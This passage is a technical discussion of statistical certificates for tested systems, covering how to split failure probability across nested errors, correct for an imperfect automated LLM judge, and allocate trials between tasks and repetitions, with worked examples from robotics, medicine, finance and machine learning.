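Their outer test chooses between two hypotheses, that p is at least p₀ and that p is at most a lower value, p₁. In 2002 they adapted Abraham Wald's sequential test, which compares how probable the results are under each hypothesis after every journey. Because inner errors make these probabilities uncertain, they used the least favourable values within the limits at each step. They later found this version unsatisfactory.

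The replacement is simpler. It keeps the standard test and moves its two thresholds, from p₀ to p₀(1 − α′) and from p₁ to 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − β′). It therefore works with a fixed number of journeys as well as with Wald's test. *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties* (Younes and Simmons, 2006) includes this replacement in its general treatment of the method.

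For example, if p₀ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.3 and both inner error limits are 0.1, the new thresholds are 0.45 and 0.37. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08. The number of journeys needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so the test needs about six times as many. With inner limits of 0.2, the thresholds would cross, at 0.40 and 0.44, and no number of journeys would be enough.

The task certificate has no such breaking point because it uses only one of the two limits. A model checker must accept good systems as well as reject bad ones, but a certificate only has to avoid false claims, and good tasks that fall short never cause a false claim.

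### A mistake in dividing the inner errors

Nested checking still requires some division of the failure probability inside each journey, where the software combines verdicts about many states. The early work contains mistakes in this step. To check that several conditions all hold, the 2002 procedure divides the limit on the probability of accepting a false statement by the number of conditions, but uses the full limit on the probability of rejecting a true statement for each condition.

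The limit on wrong rejections should be divided among the conditions, rather than the limit on wrong acceptances, β′. If the combined statement is false, at least one condition is false, and the software accepts the statement only if it accepts that condition, which happens with probability at most β′ without any division. If the combined statement is true, rejecting any one condition is enough to reject it wrongly, so the probabilities of wrong rejection add up. With ten true conditions and a rejection limit of 0.01 for each, independent tests could reject the combined statement with probability 0.096.

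Younes acknowledged in an annotation to the Ymer paper that the software handled combined statements, and therefore nested ones, incorrectly. As a result, the published running times for the purely statistical method on the robot problem are misleading. The formula for shifting the outer thresholds does not depend on this mistake, but its result is only as reliable as the inner error limits the user enters.

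### The same correction in medical testing

Epidemiologists correct for imperfect tests similarly. A diagnostic test's *sensitivity* is the fraction of infected people it detects. If the test misses some of them, the share of people who test positive understates the share who are infected. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula that corrects an estimated infection rate for missed infections and false alarms. Veterinarians use the correction for missed infections in surveys meant to show that a disease is absent or rare. If 200 randomly chosen animals all test negative on a test with a sensitivity of 95%, the infection rate in a large population is at most 0.0240 with 99% confidence, as in the task certificate with β = 0.05.

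In the task certificate, 1 − β is a lower limit on the sensitivity. The tester cannot also subtract false alarms, as Rogan and Gladen do, because the false-alarm rate depends on how many good tasks are close to B. A good task's chance of falling short drops from nearly 1 just above B to nearly 0 far above it.

Neither of the two certificates by Schnitzer and colleagues uses this correction.

### Claims that need another method

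The undivided certificate supports a claim about the population, but it is weak evidence about which sampled tasks are safe. Suppose all 200 tasks have true success rates just below 0.9. At β = 0.05, about ten will pass by mistake. The other 190 count as shortfalls, so ε is 1 and the certificate is still valid. But a user who assumed the ten passing tasks were safe would be wrong about all ten. To be 99% confident that every task on a list meets B, the tester needs Holm's method or the all-must-hold rule.

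The formula is also unsuitable for a fixed list of tasks that was not drawn at random from a population, such as a set of manoeuvres that a regulator prescribes. There is no sampling risk to account for, and the tester wants to know how many tasks on the list are bad. If at least one is bad, the probability that all of them pass is at most β. With β = 0.01 and no shortfalls, the tester can state with 99% confidence that every task on the list meets B, without dividing the failure probability. If one task falls short, a similar calculation shows that at most two tasks on the list are bad, but it does not establish whether there is a second bad task or which one it is. A claim that the other 199 specific tasks all meet B again requires a much smaller β.

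Independence matters more here than under the all-must-hold rule, whose per-item part uses the union bound and so doesn't require it. Errors in Ymer can be dependent because it saves time by storing its verdict on a state and reusing it, so one wrong verdict can affect every later journey through that state. In the task certificate, suppose that, with probability 0.05, a faulty sensor reports success in every trial on every task. Each per-item bound could still satisfy β = 0.05, but if the population is bad, the tester would issue a false certificate at least 5% of the time, five times as often as δ allows.

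## Errors that all items share

A faulty sensor is an extreme example of an error shared by many items. A more common shared error arises when the tester estimates a single quantity and uses it for every item. Suppose that in the running example a program, rather than a person, judges from video whether each of the 200,000 trials succeeded. The program marks some failed trials as successes, and the tester estimates how often this happens from one batch of trials that people have checked. If the estimate is too low, the tester overrates the policy on all 200 tasks.

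The undivided certificate can't account for this error, because it assumes that errors are independent across items. If the limit on the program's error rate is wrong, all the bad tasks may go undetected together. Sampling more tasks doesn't help, because the same wrong limit applies to the new ones. The tester therefore normally has to reserve part of δ for the shared quantity.

### The worst case over a confidence set

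Call the shared quantity η. The general method has two steps:

1. Use data to build a confidence set that contains η with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
2. For each value in the set, compute the certificate that would be valid if η had that value, with failure probability δ₂. Report the weakest of these certificates.

The reported certificate can be false only if the set misses η or the certificate computed at the true η is false. By the union bound, the probability of a false report is at most δ₁ + δ₂, which the tester sets equal to δ. The tester doesn't have to divide δ₂ among the values in the set, even if there are infinitely many, because only the certificate at the true value needs to hold. Both steps can use the same data, since the union bound does not require independence.

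In the running example, let η be the program's catch rate, the probability that it marks a failed trial as a failure. Suppose it caught all 200 failed trials in the checked batch. With δ₁ = 0.001, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the catch rate is 0.966. On a task with a true success rate of 0.9, the program therefore passes at most 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.034 = 0.9034 of the trials. To allow for this, the tester requires each per-item bound to reach 0.9034 instead of 0.9, which at β = 0.01 raises the pass mark from 922 successes to about 925. The per-item errors still need no share of δ, so the remaining 0.009 goes to the undivided certificate, which raises ε from 0.0230 to 0.0235.

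### Two-step tests in statistics

Statisticians call a quantity like η a nuisance parameter because they need it for the calculation but aren't interested in its value. Roger Berger and Dennis Boos proposed the two-step method for p-values in 1994. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed if a hypothesis is true. When this probability depends on a nuisance parameter, the safe choice is its maximum over all possible values of the parameter. Berger and Boos take the maximum only over a confidence set for the parameter and add the set's failure probability to the result.

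One example compares 14 successes in 47 trials with 48 successes in 283. The hypothesis is that both groups have the same success rate, and the nuisance parameter is that common rate. Maximizing the p-value over all rates from 0 to 1 gives 0.061, because the p-value spikes at rates near 0 and 1, which the data clearly rule out. A 99.9% confidence interval for the common rate runs from 0.123 to 0.267. The maximum over this interval is 0.036, and adding the interval's error probability of 0.001 gives a p-value of 0.037.

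Berger and Boos recommend choosing a very small failure probability for the confidence set, such as 0.001 or 0.0001, before looking at the data. The resulting p-value can never be smaller than this failure probability, so a large failure probability would make strong evidence impossible.

Romano, Shaikh and Wolf (2014), in *A Practical Two-Step Method for Testing Moment Inequalities*, recommend a larger share, one tenth of the total. They test whether several averages are all zero or negative, a question that arises in economic models of competing firms. The usual test assumes the hardest case, that every average is exactly zero, which makes it too cautious when some averages are far below zero. Romano and colleagues first compute upper confidence bounds for all the averages together, then assume the largest values consistent with both these bounds and the hypothesis.

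Their simulations used a total error limit of 0.05 and allotted 0.005 of it to the first step. A larger share for the first step generally reduced the test's power, its chance of detecting a false hypothesis. A smaller share did not noticeably change power but required more computation, because they find the bounds by resampling the data, and rarer events take more resamples to estimate. In one setting with ten averages, the first step raised average power from 23.9% to 51.0%.

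*Supplement to "A Practical Two-Step Method for Testing Moment Inequalities"* (2014) describes how to choose the share that maximises average power. This method requires the user to list the alternatives that matter and give each a weight, so the paper suggests one tenth as a simpler choice.

Several earlier two-stage tests built a confidence set and then used the full error limit in the second step, reserving none of it for the chance that the set was wrong. As Romano and colleagues point out, one justification was that the set's failure probability would tend to zero as the sample grew. A tester with a fixed sample can't rely on that.

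### Importance weights

The same problem arises in machine learning when a system moves to a new setting. A classifier can output a prediction set, a list of labels meant to include the correct one, instead of a single label. Developers use labelled calibration examples to decide how long the lists must be. Under *covariate shift*, the new setting has a different mix of inputs, but each input has the same chance of each label as before. For example, a self-driving car might learn from images taken by day and night but operate only at night.

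Developers use importance weights to correct for the shift between the old setting and the new one. An input's weight is its probability in the new setting divided by its probability in the old one. A wrong weight affects every calibration example it applies to, and through those examples it affects the whole prediction procedure.

Park, Lee and colleagues (*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, 2021) first assume the weights are known. They keep each calibration example with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. The examples they keep are a random sample from the new setting, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies. When the weights are unknown, they group the inputs into ten bins and compute a confidence interval for each bin's weight.

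The highest error rate these intervals allow is easy to find. The method gives each example the largest weight in its interval if the prediction set misses the correct label, and the smallest if the set contains it. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) adapts the approach to shifts in label frequency, where it is simpler because there are only finitely many weights.

Park and colleagues split δ equally between the weights and the Clopper–Pearson bound. Their δ was 0.00001, and halving so small a number widens a margin of the form c√ln(1/δ) by only 3%. They tested their method on nine shifts with a target error rate of at most 0.1, and its average error was between 0.049 and 0.078. A version that treated the estimated weights as exact exceeded 0.1 on three of the shifts and produced shorter lists. When the new setting consisted of sketches, its lists averaged 26 of 345 possible labels,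 compared with 40 for the method that allowed for errors in the weights.

Keeping only some of the examples wastes data when a few weights are large. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the old population and 1% of the new one. The largest weight is about 21, so the method of Park and colleagues keeps only about 5% of the calibration examples. Pournaderi uses all of them, each with its weight, and adds a safety margin that depends on features of the weights such as their average square. If a developer has to estimate these features, Pournaderi reserves a share δ′ of δ for the estimation and computes the margin with the remaining δ − δ′.

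Estimating the weights is a separate problem. If the developer has an interval for each weight, Pournaderi's method can use the worst case within those intervals and keep an exact guarantee. With only a point estimate, the guaranteed error rate rises by an unknown amount that depends on how wrong the weights are. The developer can't estimate this amount from the calibration data, because the same data could have come with different weights.

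Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, study *label shift*, in which class frequencies change but examples of each class look the same as before. They use labelled data to estimate how often a classifier predicts each class for each true class, then compare this with how often it predicts each class in the new setting. This takes K² + K confidence intervals for K classes, or 110 for ten classes, and the union bound divides the failure probability equally among them. The confidence region contains all weights that satisfy the equations for some values within the intervals.

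Li and colleagues split the total failure probability very unevenly. They allot 0.0002 to the weights and 0.1 to the chance that a prediction set misses the correct label. The sum limits the chance that the next prediction is wrong, so the guarantee is 89.98% coverage of individual predictions. This differs from a certificate's confidence, but the reasoning about the split is the same. When they used point estimates from 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled examples, coverage fell clearly below 90%.

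The method is valid only if the search finds the worst case. Li and colleagues obtained their shortest reliable lists by trying 1,000 random points in the confidence region and taking the worst. They acknowledge that random sampling may miss the worst case and that the theorem doesn't apply when they use it. For a simpler, box-shaped region they computed the worst case exactly, but the lists were longer.

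### An automated judge of AI outputs

Developers of large language models often use another language model as a judge. The judge can check thousands of outputs cheaply, but it misses some failures and flags some good outputs. All outputs share the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate, which developers estimate from a much smaller set labelled by people.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses Rogan and Gladen's correction from medical testing for this purpose, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same relationship to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit r. If the judge has catch rate s and false-alarm rate f, a model that fails at exactly the rate r has a flagged rate of

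f + (s − f)r.

Their test certifies the model if the observed flagged rate is far enough below this value. They add the variances of the three estimates (the flagged rate, s and f) and take a single normal margin from the total, instead of dividing the error limit. Two independent errors with standard deviations a and b have a combined standard deviation of √(a² + b²), which is less than a + b, so this margin is smaller than the sum of separate margins.

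Getting the smaller margin means giving up an exact guarantee. Feng and colleagues say their error control holds for finite samples, but their theorem bounds the error probability only by the chosen level plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. These terms can be large when the judge caught every known failure, because the test then treats the catch rate as known exactly.

Suppose the limit is 10%, the model fails exactly 10% of the time, and the judge catches 80% of failures and never raises a false alarm. The tester has ten known failures and 3,000 judged outputs. The judge has a 10.7% chance of catching all ten known failures. If it does, the test certifies the model when the judge flags fewer than about 9.1% of the outputs, and the judge will flag about 8%. The tester therefore issues a false certificate more than 10% of the time while aiming for 5%. With the two-step method and an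 equal split, the tester would allow for a catch rate as low as 69% and require a flagged rate well below 6.9%. Feng and colleagues note that the normal approximation may be poor for very small labelled sets or rare failures, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for those cases.

They also measured how much the tester loses by estimating the judge's error rates. In their simulations, every practical method missed more good models than a test given the exact rates. They call this difference the "oracle gap". With a poor judge, a tester could do better by using only the human labels.

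### Dividing δ between the judge and the sample

Suppose a judge flags none of 3,000 randomly drawn new outputs and has caught all 200 failures in a separate labelled set. The tester wants an upper bound on the model's failure rate θ with δ = 0.05.

By the same reasoning as for the undivided certificate, the judge flags an output with probability at least sθ, so the failure rate is at most the flagged rate divided by s. The worst case over the confidence set for s is its lower end, which gives

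θ ≤ (1 − δ₂^(1/3000)) / δ₁^(1/200).

| Judge's share δ₁ | Sampling share δ₂ | Catch rate at least | Flagged rate at most | Failure rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.982 | 0.00123 | 0.00125 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.977 | 0.00107 | 0.00110 |
| 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.966 | 0.00100 | 0.00104 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0499 | 0.955 | 0.00100 | 0.00105 |

If the tester knew that the judge caught every failure, the bound would be 0.00100. A share of 0.001 for the judge gives a bound within 4% of that, while an equal split gives one 25% above it.

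Cutting the judge's share of the failure probability tenfold lowers the bound on its catch rate by only about 1%, because the 200 known failures show that the rate is high. But halving the sampling share from 0.05 to 0.025 raises the bound on the flagged rate by 23%.

To find the best split, take the logarithm of the failure-rate bound. Since 1 − δ₂^(1/3000) is very close to ln(1/δ₂)/3000, the logarithm is approximately

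ln ln(1/δ₂) − ln 3000 + ln(1/δ₁)/200.

Moving a small amount of δ from the sample to the judge lowers the last term at the rate 1/(200δ₁) and raises the first at the rate 1/(δ₂ ln(1/δ₂)). By the marginal-loss rule, these rates are equal at the best split, so

δ₁ = δ₂ ln(1/δ₂)/200.

With δ₂ close to 0.05, this is about 0.00074, or 1.5% of δ. The number of new outputs doesn't affect the best split, because it scales the bound by the same factor at every split. The exact share also has little effect on the bound. If the tester followed Romano and colleagues and gave the judge a tenth of δ, the bound would be 0.00106, which is 2% above the best possible value.

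The judge's share should be larger when the tester has tried the judge on fewer known failures. With 10 known failures, all caught, 10 replaces 200 in the formula, and the best share is about 0.012, a quarter of δ. The bound is then 0.0017, compared with 0.0018 for an equal split and 0.0020 for a share of 0.001. With three known failures, the judge should get more than half of δ. Misses affect the best share less. If the judge had caught 180 of 200 known failures, its best share would still be below 0.002, although the bound would be weaker.

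A larger share also makes sense when sampling uncertainty is small. If the judge flags 300 of the 3,000 outputs, the tester already knows the flagged rate fairly precisely and gains less from a large δ₂. The best share for a judge that caught all 200 known failures is then about 0.009.

### A rule that avoids the division

By our calculation, a tester who plans for only one favourable outcome can avoid dividing δ. Suppose the tester decides in advance to issue a certificate only if the judge catches all 200 known failures and flags none of the 3,000 new outputs. For a given θ, the probability of both is at most

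s^200 × (1 − sθ)^3000.

A poor judge makes the second factor larger but the first much smaller. When θ is 0.00100, the product is greatest at s = 1, where it equals 0.05. The tester can therefore certify θ ≤ 0.00100, the same bound as with a perfect judge. With only 10 known failures, the rule still gives this bound, while the two-step method gives 0.0017.

But if the judge misses one known failure or flags one new output, this tester cannot certify anything. In 1957, Robert Buehler showed how to extend such rules to other outcomes by ranking the outcomes in advance from most to least favourable. The ranking determines how strong the certificate is after each outcome, and the calculation gets harder as the number of shared quantities grows. The two-step method needs no ranking and works with any valid confidence set.

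### Whether the catch rate carries over

The calculations for the judge assume that it catches failures among the new outputs at least as often as it caught the known ones. This would hold if the 200 known failures were a random sample of the failures the model now produces, but they rarely are. If the model fails once in 1,000 outputs, people would have to read about 200,000 outputs to find 200 failures. Testers are therefore likely to use failures from older models or failures they provoked deliberately, and these may be easier to recognise.

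Giving the judge a larger share of δ does not solve this problem, because δ₁ covers only chance variation among the known failures. If the judge catches every failure of the old kind but only half of the new ones, the failure rate could be 0.0020, about twice the certified limit, without contradicting the data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates may differ from one evaluated model to another. It also warns that a mismatch between the labelled and new outputs can bias the results without being detected by the paper's diagnostics.

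Choosing the judge can have a similar effect. If a tester tries several judges on the same 200 failures and keeps the best, the chosen judge's measured catch rate will tend to be too high. Feng and colleagues recommend choosing the judge on separate data or correcting for the number of judges tried.

Importance weights depend on a similar assumption. Li and colleagues tested their method on street images, with Singapore as the old setting and Boston as the new one. Even when they used the true class frequencies, coverage was below 90%, probably because objects of the same class looked different in the two cities. The prediction sets based on confidence regions stayed above 90%, but only because the regions were wide enough to compensate for some of the mismatch. More data shrinks the regions and removes this accidental protection.

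The task certificate needs an even stronger assumption than the one for the 3,000 outputs, where only the judge's average catch rate over all new failures matters. In the running example, the video program's catch rate must be at least 0.966 on every bad task. A program that recognises 97% of failed trials overall might miss nearly all of them on tasks where the camera's view is blocked, and the policy would appear to succeed on those tasks. To guard against this, the tester could check failed trials from each kind of task separately and divide δ₁ among the kinds. With ten kinds and 200 checked failures of each, all recognised, the lower bound on the catch rate for each kind would be 0.955 instead of 0.966.

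## How many items to sample and how many trials to give each

Choosing the numbers of tasks and trials affects the certificate far more than redividing δ does. The table shows three ways to use 200,000 trials under the undivided certificate, which leaves δ whole and divides the sampling bound by 1 − β. Both δ and β are 0.01. The last column gives a typical ε when every task has a true success rate of 0.94.

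| Tasks × trials | Hoeffding margin | Observed success rate needed for B = 0.9 | ε with no shortfalls | ε if every true rate is 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 4,000 | 0.024 | 91.1% | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 200 × 1,000 | 0.048 | 92.2% | 0.023 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 × 200 | 0.107 | 95.0% | 0.0046 | 0.70 |

When there are no shortfalls, ε is roughly inversely proportional to the number of tasks. The margin grows with the square root of that number, because more tasks leave fewer trials for each. Halving ε therefore takes about twice as many tasks, which widens the margin by about 41%.

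The best design depends on how close the tasks' true success rates are to B. If every task has a rate of 0.99, all of them will almost certainly pass under any of the designs, and the design with 1,000 tasks gives by far the smallest ε. If every task has a rate of 0.94, 200 trials per task are usually too few to show that the rate is above 0.9, and about 660 of the 1,000 tasks fail.

Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off by plotting the certified share of safe tasks against the threshold B. The plot is a staircase that steps down wherever another task falls short. More trials per task move the steps to higher thresholds, while more tasks make the steps smaller and more numerous.

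This choice also depends on how the tester handles δ. Under the all-must-hold rule, β has to shrink as tasks are added, so with an equal split the margin for 1,000 tasks would be 0.175 instead of 0.107.

### A rule for the number of tasks

Let T be the total number of trials and f the density of tasks just above B, as in the marginal-loss rule. If no task is bad, ε is roughly the sum of two terms, one for the limited number of tasks and one for good tasks that fall short:

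ln(1/δ)/n + f√(n ln(1/β)/(2T)).

The sum is smallest when

n = [2 ln(1/δ) / (f√(ln(1/β)/(2T)))]^(2/3).

For T = 200,000 and β = 0.01, the best design has about 200 tasks if 1% of the population lies in a band of performance 0.01 wide. At a tenth of that density, it has about 900 tasks with 220 trials each, and at five times that density, it has 67 tasks with 3,000 trials each. The exact number of tasks is not critical, since halving or doubling it at the 1% density would raise ε by less than 0.01.

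At the best n, the tester should expect 2 ln(1/δ), or about nine, good tasks to fall short. If every task passes easily, the tester has probably run too many trials on each and sampled too few tasks.

These figures use Hoeffding margins. For trials that succeed or fail, the Clopper–Pearson margin near 0.9 is less than half as wide, so the tester needs fewer trials per task. The best design at the middle density is then about 330 tasks with 600 trials each.

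A tester who chooses n and β together should use a larger β than one who has to work with 200 tasks. With the best n, the approximate ε is proportional to (ln(1/β))^(1/3)/(1 − β), which is smallest at β ≈ 0.15 for any f and T. At the middle density, ε is about 0.072 with β = 0.01, 0.065 with β = 0.05 and 0.062 with β = 0.15, so the default of 0.05 still works well.

### When a new task is expensive

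The rule assumes that setting up a new task takes no time or money. This is nearly true for simulated robots such as Cheetah and Walker, which need only a change of settings for a new task. For a physical robot, a new task may require a new building or test course, while another trial of the same task takes a few minutes.

Suppose setting up a task costs as much as 10,000 trials. The design with 200 tasks and 1,000 trials each then costs as much as 2.2 million trials, 91% of it for setup. For the same money, the tester could run 146 tasks with 5,000 trials each, which cuts the Hoeffding margin from 0.048 to 0.021. If no tasks fall short, ε rises from 0.023 to 0.031. At the middle density, however, fewer good tasks fall short, and ε drops from about 0.10 to about 0.07.

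For a fixed total budget of T trials, the overhead of adding a task affects the best number of tasks but not the best number of trials on each. If this overhead equals c trials, the tester can run m trials on each of n = T/(c + m) tasks. The first term of the sum becomes (c + m) ln(1/δ)/T, where c only adds a constant that does not depend on m. In the example, the tester should run about 5,000 trials per task even if adding tasks has no overhead, but the budget would then allow 440 tasks.

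With only ten test sites, ε is at least 0.37, however long the robot runs at each.

### Two-level simulation in finance

Banks face the same choice when they estimate the risk of a portfolio. An outer simulation draws market scenarios, and an inner simulation estimates the portfolio's loss in each one. Each scenario corresponds to an item, and each inner run corresponds to a trial. Operations researchers call this two-level or nested simulation.

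Broadie, Du and Moallemi (2011), in *Efficient Risk Estimation via Nested Sequential Simulation*, study the probability that the loss exceeds a threshold, which is the counterpart of θ. The simplest estimate is the share of scenarios whose estimated loss is over the threshold. Its variance shrinks like 1/n and its bias like 1/m, so its mean squared error is roughly

A/n + G/m²,

where A and G depend on the portfolio. For a total of k inner runs, the error is smallest when n grows like k^(2/3) and m like k^(1/3). With eight times the budget, the bank should use four times as many scenarios and twice as many runs in each.

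For the task certificate, the rule above calls for twice as many tasks and four times as many trials on each when the budget grows eightfold, the reverse of the split for an estimate. In an estimate, good tasks that look bad offset bad tasks that look good, and only the difference causes bias. A certificate can't rely on this cancellation, so it needs a safety margin, which shrinks only like 1/√m.

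The difference is large in the running example. If 2% of tasks are bad and the density around B is 1, the formula of Broadie and colleagues gives about 1,350 tasks with 150 trials each for a tester who only wants the best estimate of θ.

That design would be a poor basis for a certificate. At the smallest mean squared error, the bias is 0.71 times the standard deviation. If the bias makes the system look safer than it is, a normal upper bound with a nominal confidence of 99% fails about 5% of the time. Zhu, Liu and Kuang (2025) describe a method for confidence intervals that avoids this problem by making m grow faster than √n, which makes the bias negligible in large samples. The task certificate doesn't need this condition, because its per-item bounds are valid for any number of trials.

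The best allocation also depends on what the user wants to estimate. *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty* (2015) again recommends that the number of outer samples grow with the square of the number of inner ones, and suggests a small pilot to estimate the unknown variances. But *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) says that if the aim is to estimate how much true performance varies between scenarios, the best number of inner runs is the same for any budget, so extra budget should go to new scenarios.

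Lan, Nelson and Staum (2010), in *A Confidence Interval Procedure for Expected Shortfall Risk Measurement via Two-Level Simulation*, construct a confidence interval for expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst scenarios. They combine empirical likelihood, which gives confidence intervals without assuming a particular distribution, with methods for finding the best of several systems. Those methods save effort because mild scenarios do not affect the average.

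An interval for expected shortfall has to allow for an unrepresentative draw of scenarios and for errors in the estimated losses. If early runs are used to decide which scenarios to drop, it also has to allow for dropping one with a high loss. The union bound can cover all three by giving each a share of the failure probability. The undivided certificate doesn't need this split because it only counts tasks below B, whereas expected shortfall depends on the size of each of the worst losses.

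Giving every scenario the same number of inner runs is wasteful. Broadie and colleagues give each new run to the scenario where it is most likely to change the estimate, usually one close to the threshold. A simplified version of this method reduces the mean squared error at a rate close to k^(−4/5), compared with k^(−2/3) for equal allocation. In their experiments, the full method performed up to 100 times better than the alternatives. *Estimating Expected Shortfall with Stochastic Kriging* (Liu and Staum, 2009) concentrates effort on the scenarios with the largest losses and uses the results from one scenario to predict losses in similar ones.

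Confidence sequences can similarly reduce the number of trials needed for the task certificate. At β = 0.01, a task that never fails reaches B = 0.9 after 44 trials, or after somewhat more trials with a confidence sequence, so most of its 1,000 trials could go to other tasks.

Sharing results between scenarios can further reduce the best number of inner runs. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) reports that if performance varies smoothly enough between scenarios, almost all of the budget should go to new scenarios, with about one run in each. A certificate can't use the smoothed estimates without further assumptions, because they may not be valid for each individual task. But a tester can still get an exact guarantee from one trial per task.

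### One trial per task

Suppose the tester draws 200,000 tasks and runs the policy once on each. Every run is then an independent draw of a task and a trial together. If none fails, the usual binomial bound limits the chance q that the policy fails on its next run, on a new task:

q ≤ 1 − 0.01^(1/200,000) = 0.000023.

This holds with 99% confidence and requires neither per-item bounds nor β.

Markov's inequality turns it into a claim about tasks. If a fraction θ of tasks have failure rates above a, these tasks alone contribute at least θa to the overall chance of failure. Since that chance is at most q,

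θ ≤ q/a.

With one trial per task and no failures, setting a = 0.0046 certifies that at most 0.5% of tasks fail more than 0.46% of the time. The design with 200 tasks and 1,000 trials each, also with no failures, certifies only that at most 2.3% of tasks exceed that failure rate. At B = 0.9, where a = 0.1, the one-trial design certifies ε = 0.00023, meaning that at most 0.023% of tasks fail more than 10% of the time.

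Giving each task one trial produces the undivided certificate in another form. A task passes if its trial succeeds. A task with a failure rate above a passes with probability at most 1 − a, so β is 1 − a, and dividing by 1 − β means dividing by a. A β of 0.9954 would be far too high for a bound on a single task, but it is valid here because there are so many tasks.

The tester can get most of the benefit with far fewer tasks. For a policy that never fails, 2,000 tasks with 100 trials each certify that at most 0.62% of tasks have failure rates above 0.46%. The one-trial design gives 0.5% but needs a hundred times as many tasks, so the 100-trial design is usually the better choice if new tasks cost anything.

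### Why ordinary failures ruin the conversion

The one-trial design works badly if the policy fails occasionally on every task. Suppose every task has a 5% failure rate, within the 10% limit that B = 0.9 implies. The tester sees about 10,000 failures in 200,000 runs, and q is at most 0.051. Markov's inequality then bounds the share of bad tasks only at 51%. With 200 tasks and 1,000 trials each, almost every sample has no shortfalls, and the undivided certificate with β = 0.05 gives ε = 0.024.

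A better formula would not help. A second population, in which half the tasks fail slightly more than 10% of the time and the other half never fail, also has an overall failure rate of about 5%. Single trials on randomly drawn tasks look almost exactly the same in both populations, so the tester can't use them to tell whether half the tasks are bad or none are.

Repeated trials on the same task reveal the difference between the two populations. With two trials per task, both trials fail on 0.25% of tasks in the first population and on about 0.5% in the second. More trials per task make the populations easier to tell apart.

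At B = 0.9, the one-trial design beats testing 200 tasks with 1,000 trials each only if the policy fails in fewer than about 0.2% of runs overall. It therefore suits only policies that almost never fail.

### A one-step safety certificate

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) use Markov's inequality in this way in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*. Their system moves from one state to the next under random disturbances, and both its rules and the distribution of the disturbances are unknown. They certify that for at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the states in a safe set, the system stays in the set at the next step with probability at least 1 − α₂. Each state is an item and each disturbance is a trial.

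Their first method samples one disturbance per state. It searches for a *barrier function*, which is negative outside the safe set, never negative inside it, and may not fall too quickly from one step to the next. If the function has p adjustable coefficients, the method needs at least

N = (2/(α₁α₂)) (ln(1/δ) + p + 1)

sampled transitions. The product α₁α₂ comes from Markov's inequality, with α₁α₂ in place of q and α₂ in place of a. Halving both limits therefore quadruples the sample. With both at 0.05 and δ = 0.000001, a barrier function with four coefficients requires 15,053 transitions.

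This claim doesn't require searching for a barrier function. The method issues a certificate exactly when every sampled transition ends in the safe set, because setting all the coefficients to zero then satisfies every condition. The tester can instead apply the binomial bound directly to the transitions, which requires only 5,520 of them. That would also be enough for the paper's largest example, which has a barrier function with 128 coefficients and used 114,253 transitions.

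The second method samples several disturbances per state, which Wu and colleagues recommend when states are scarce. With 3,764 states and 45 disturbances each, it gives nearly the same guarantee as the first method, using a quarter as many states but 11 times as many transitions. The undivided certificate would need only 300 states with 45 disturbances each, or 13,500 transitions, provided that no transition leaves the safe set.

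Wu and colleagues also compare the methods on 1,000 sampled states. With one disturbance per state, they certify that at least 80% of states are safe at the next step with probability at least 0.80. With ten per state, they report 0.96 for this probability, although their theorem supports only about 0.90. The 0.96 guarantee is still correct, because the undivided certificate gives 0.993 from the same data. With one disturbance per state, the undivided certificate gives 0.931. Repeated trials help here because the number of states is fixed.

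### Guarantees for the next episode

The choice between many tasks and many trials also depends on which guarantee the user needs. Schnitzer and colleagues distinguish a task-level guarantee, which concerns average performance on a new task, from a next-episode guarantee, which concerns a single run on a new task. In their example, an industrial robot in a new warehouse may slip occasionally, but how much it gets done over many runs is what matters. For an unrepeatable medical decision, the outcome of the single run matters.

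A task-level certificate gives only a weak guarantee about the next episode. If at most 2.3% of tasks have success rates below 0.9, the next episode could still fail with probability up to 0.023 + 0.977 × 0.1, or about 12%. This worst case occurs when 2.3% of tasks always fail and the rest succeed exactly 90% of the time.

A tester can use every trial on each task for a next-episode guarantee, because the success rates observed on different tasks are independent. Schnitzer and colleagues argue instead that such guarantees are inherently inefficient because the tester can use only one trial per task. Trials on the same task are dependent, and a tester who treated 200,000 trials on 200 tasks as 200,000 independent draws would claim far too much, but using one success rate per task avoids this error.

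A simple bound uses all of them. Let Sᵢ be the observed success rate on task i. Its average value over random tasks and trials is 1 − q, and the tasks are independent, so the product of all n rates has an average value of (1 − q)^n. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds (1 − q)^n/δ with probability at most δ. With confidence 1 − δ, therefore,

q ≤ 1 − (δ × S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ)^(1/n).

If the policy succeeds in 950 of 1,000 trials on each of 200 tasks, the next run fails with probability at most 0.072. A tester who kept only one trial per task and saw ten failures would get a bound of 0.098. The bound is useless if the policy fails every trial on even one task, because the product is then zero.

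If no trial fails, the bound is 0.0228, whether the tester runs one trial per task or 1,000. The tester can't rule out that about 2% of tasks always fail and that none of them was in the sample. To lower the bound, the tester needs to sample more tasks.

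## What the stated confidence does not cover

δ limits only how often the procedure produces a false certificate, however the tester divides δ. A regulator wants to know the probability that a particular certified system is unsafe. That probability depends on which systems developers submit for testing, and δ contains no information about this selection.

Suppose the regulator approves a system if its certificate has ε of at most 0.023, and a system is unsafe if more than 2.3% of its tasks are bad. With 200 tasks, 1,000 trials per task and β = 0.01, a system passes under the undivided certificate only if no task falls short. An unsafe system passes with probability at most δ = 0.01.

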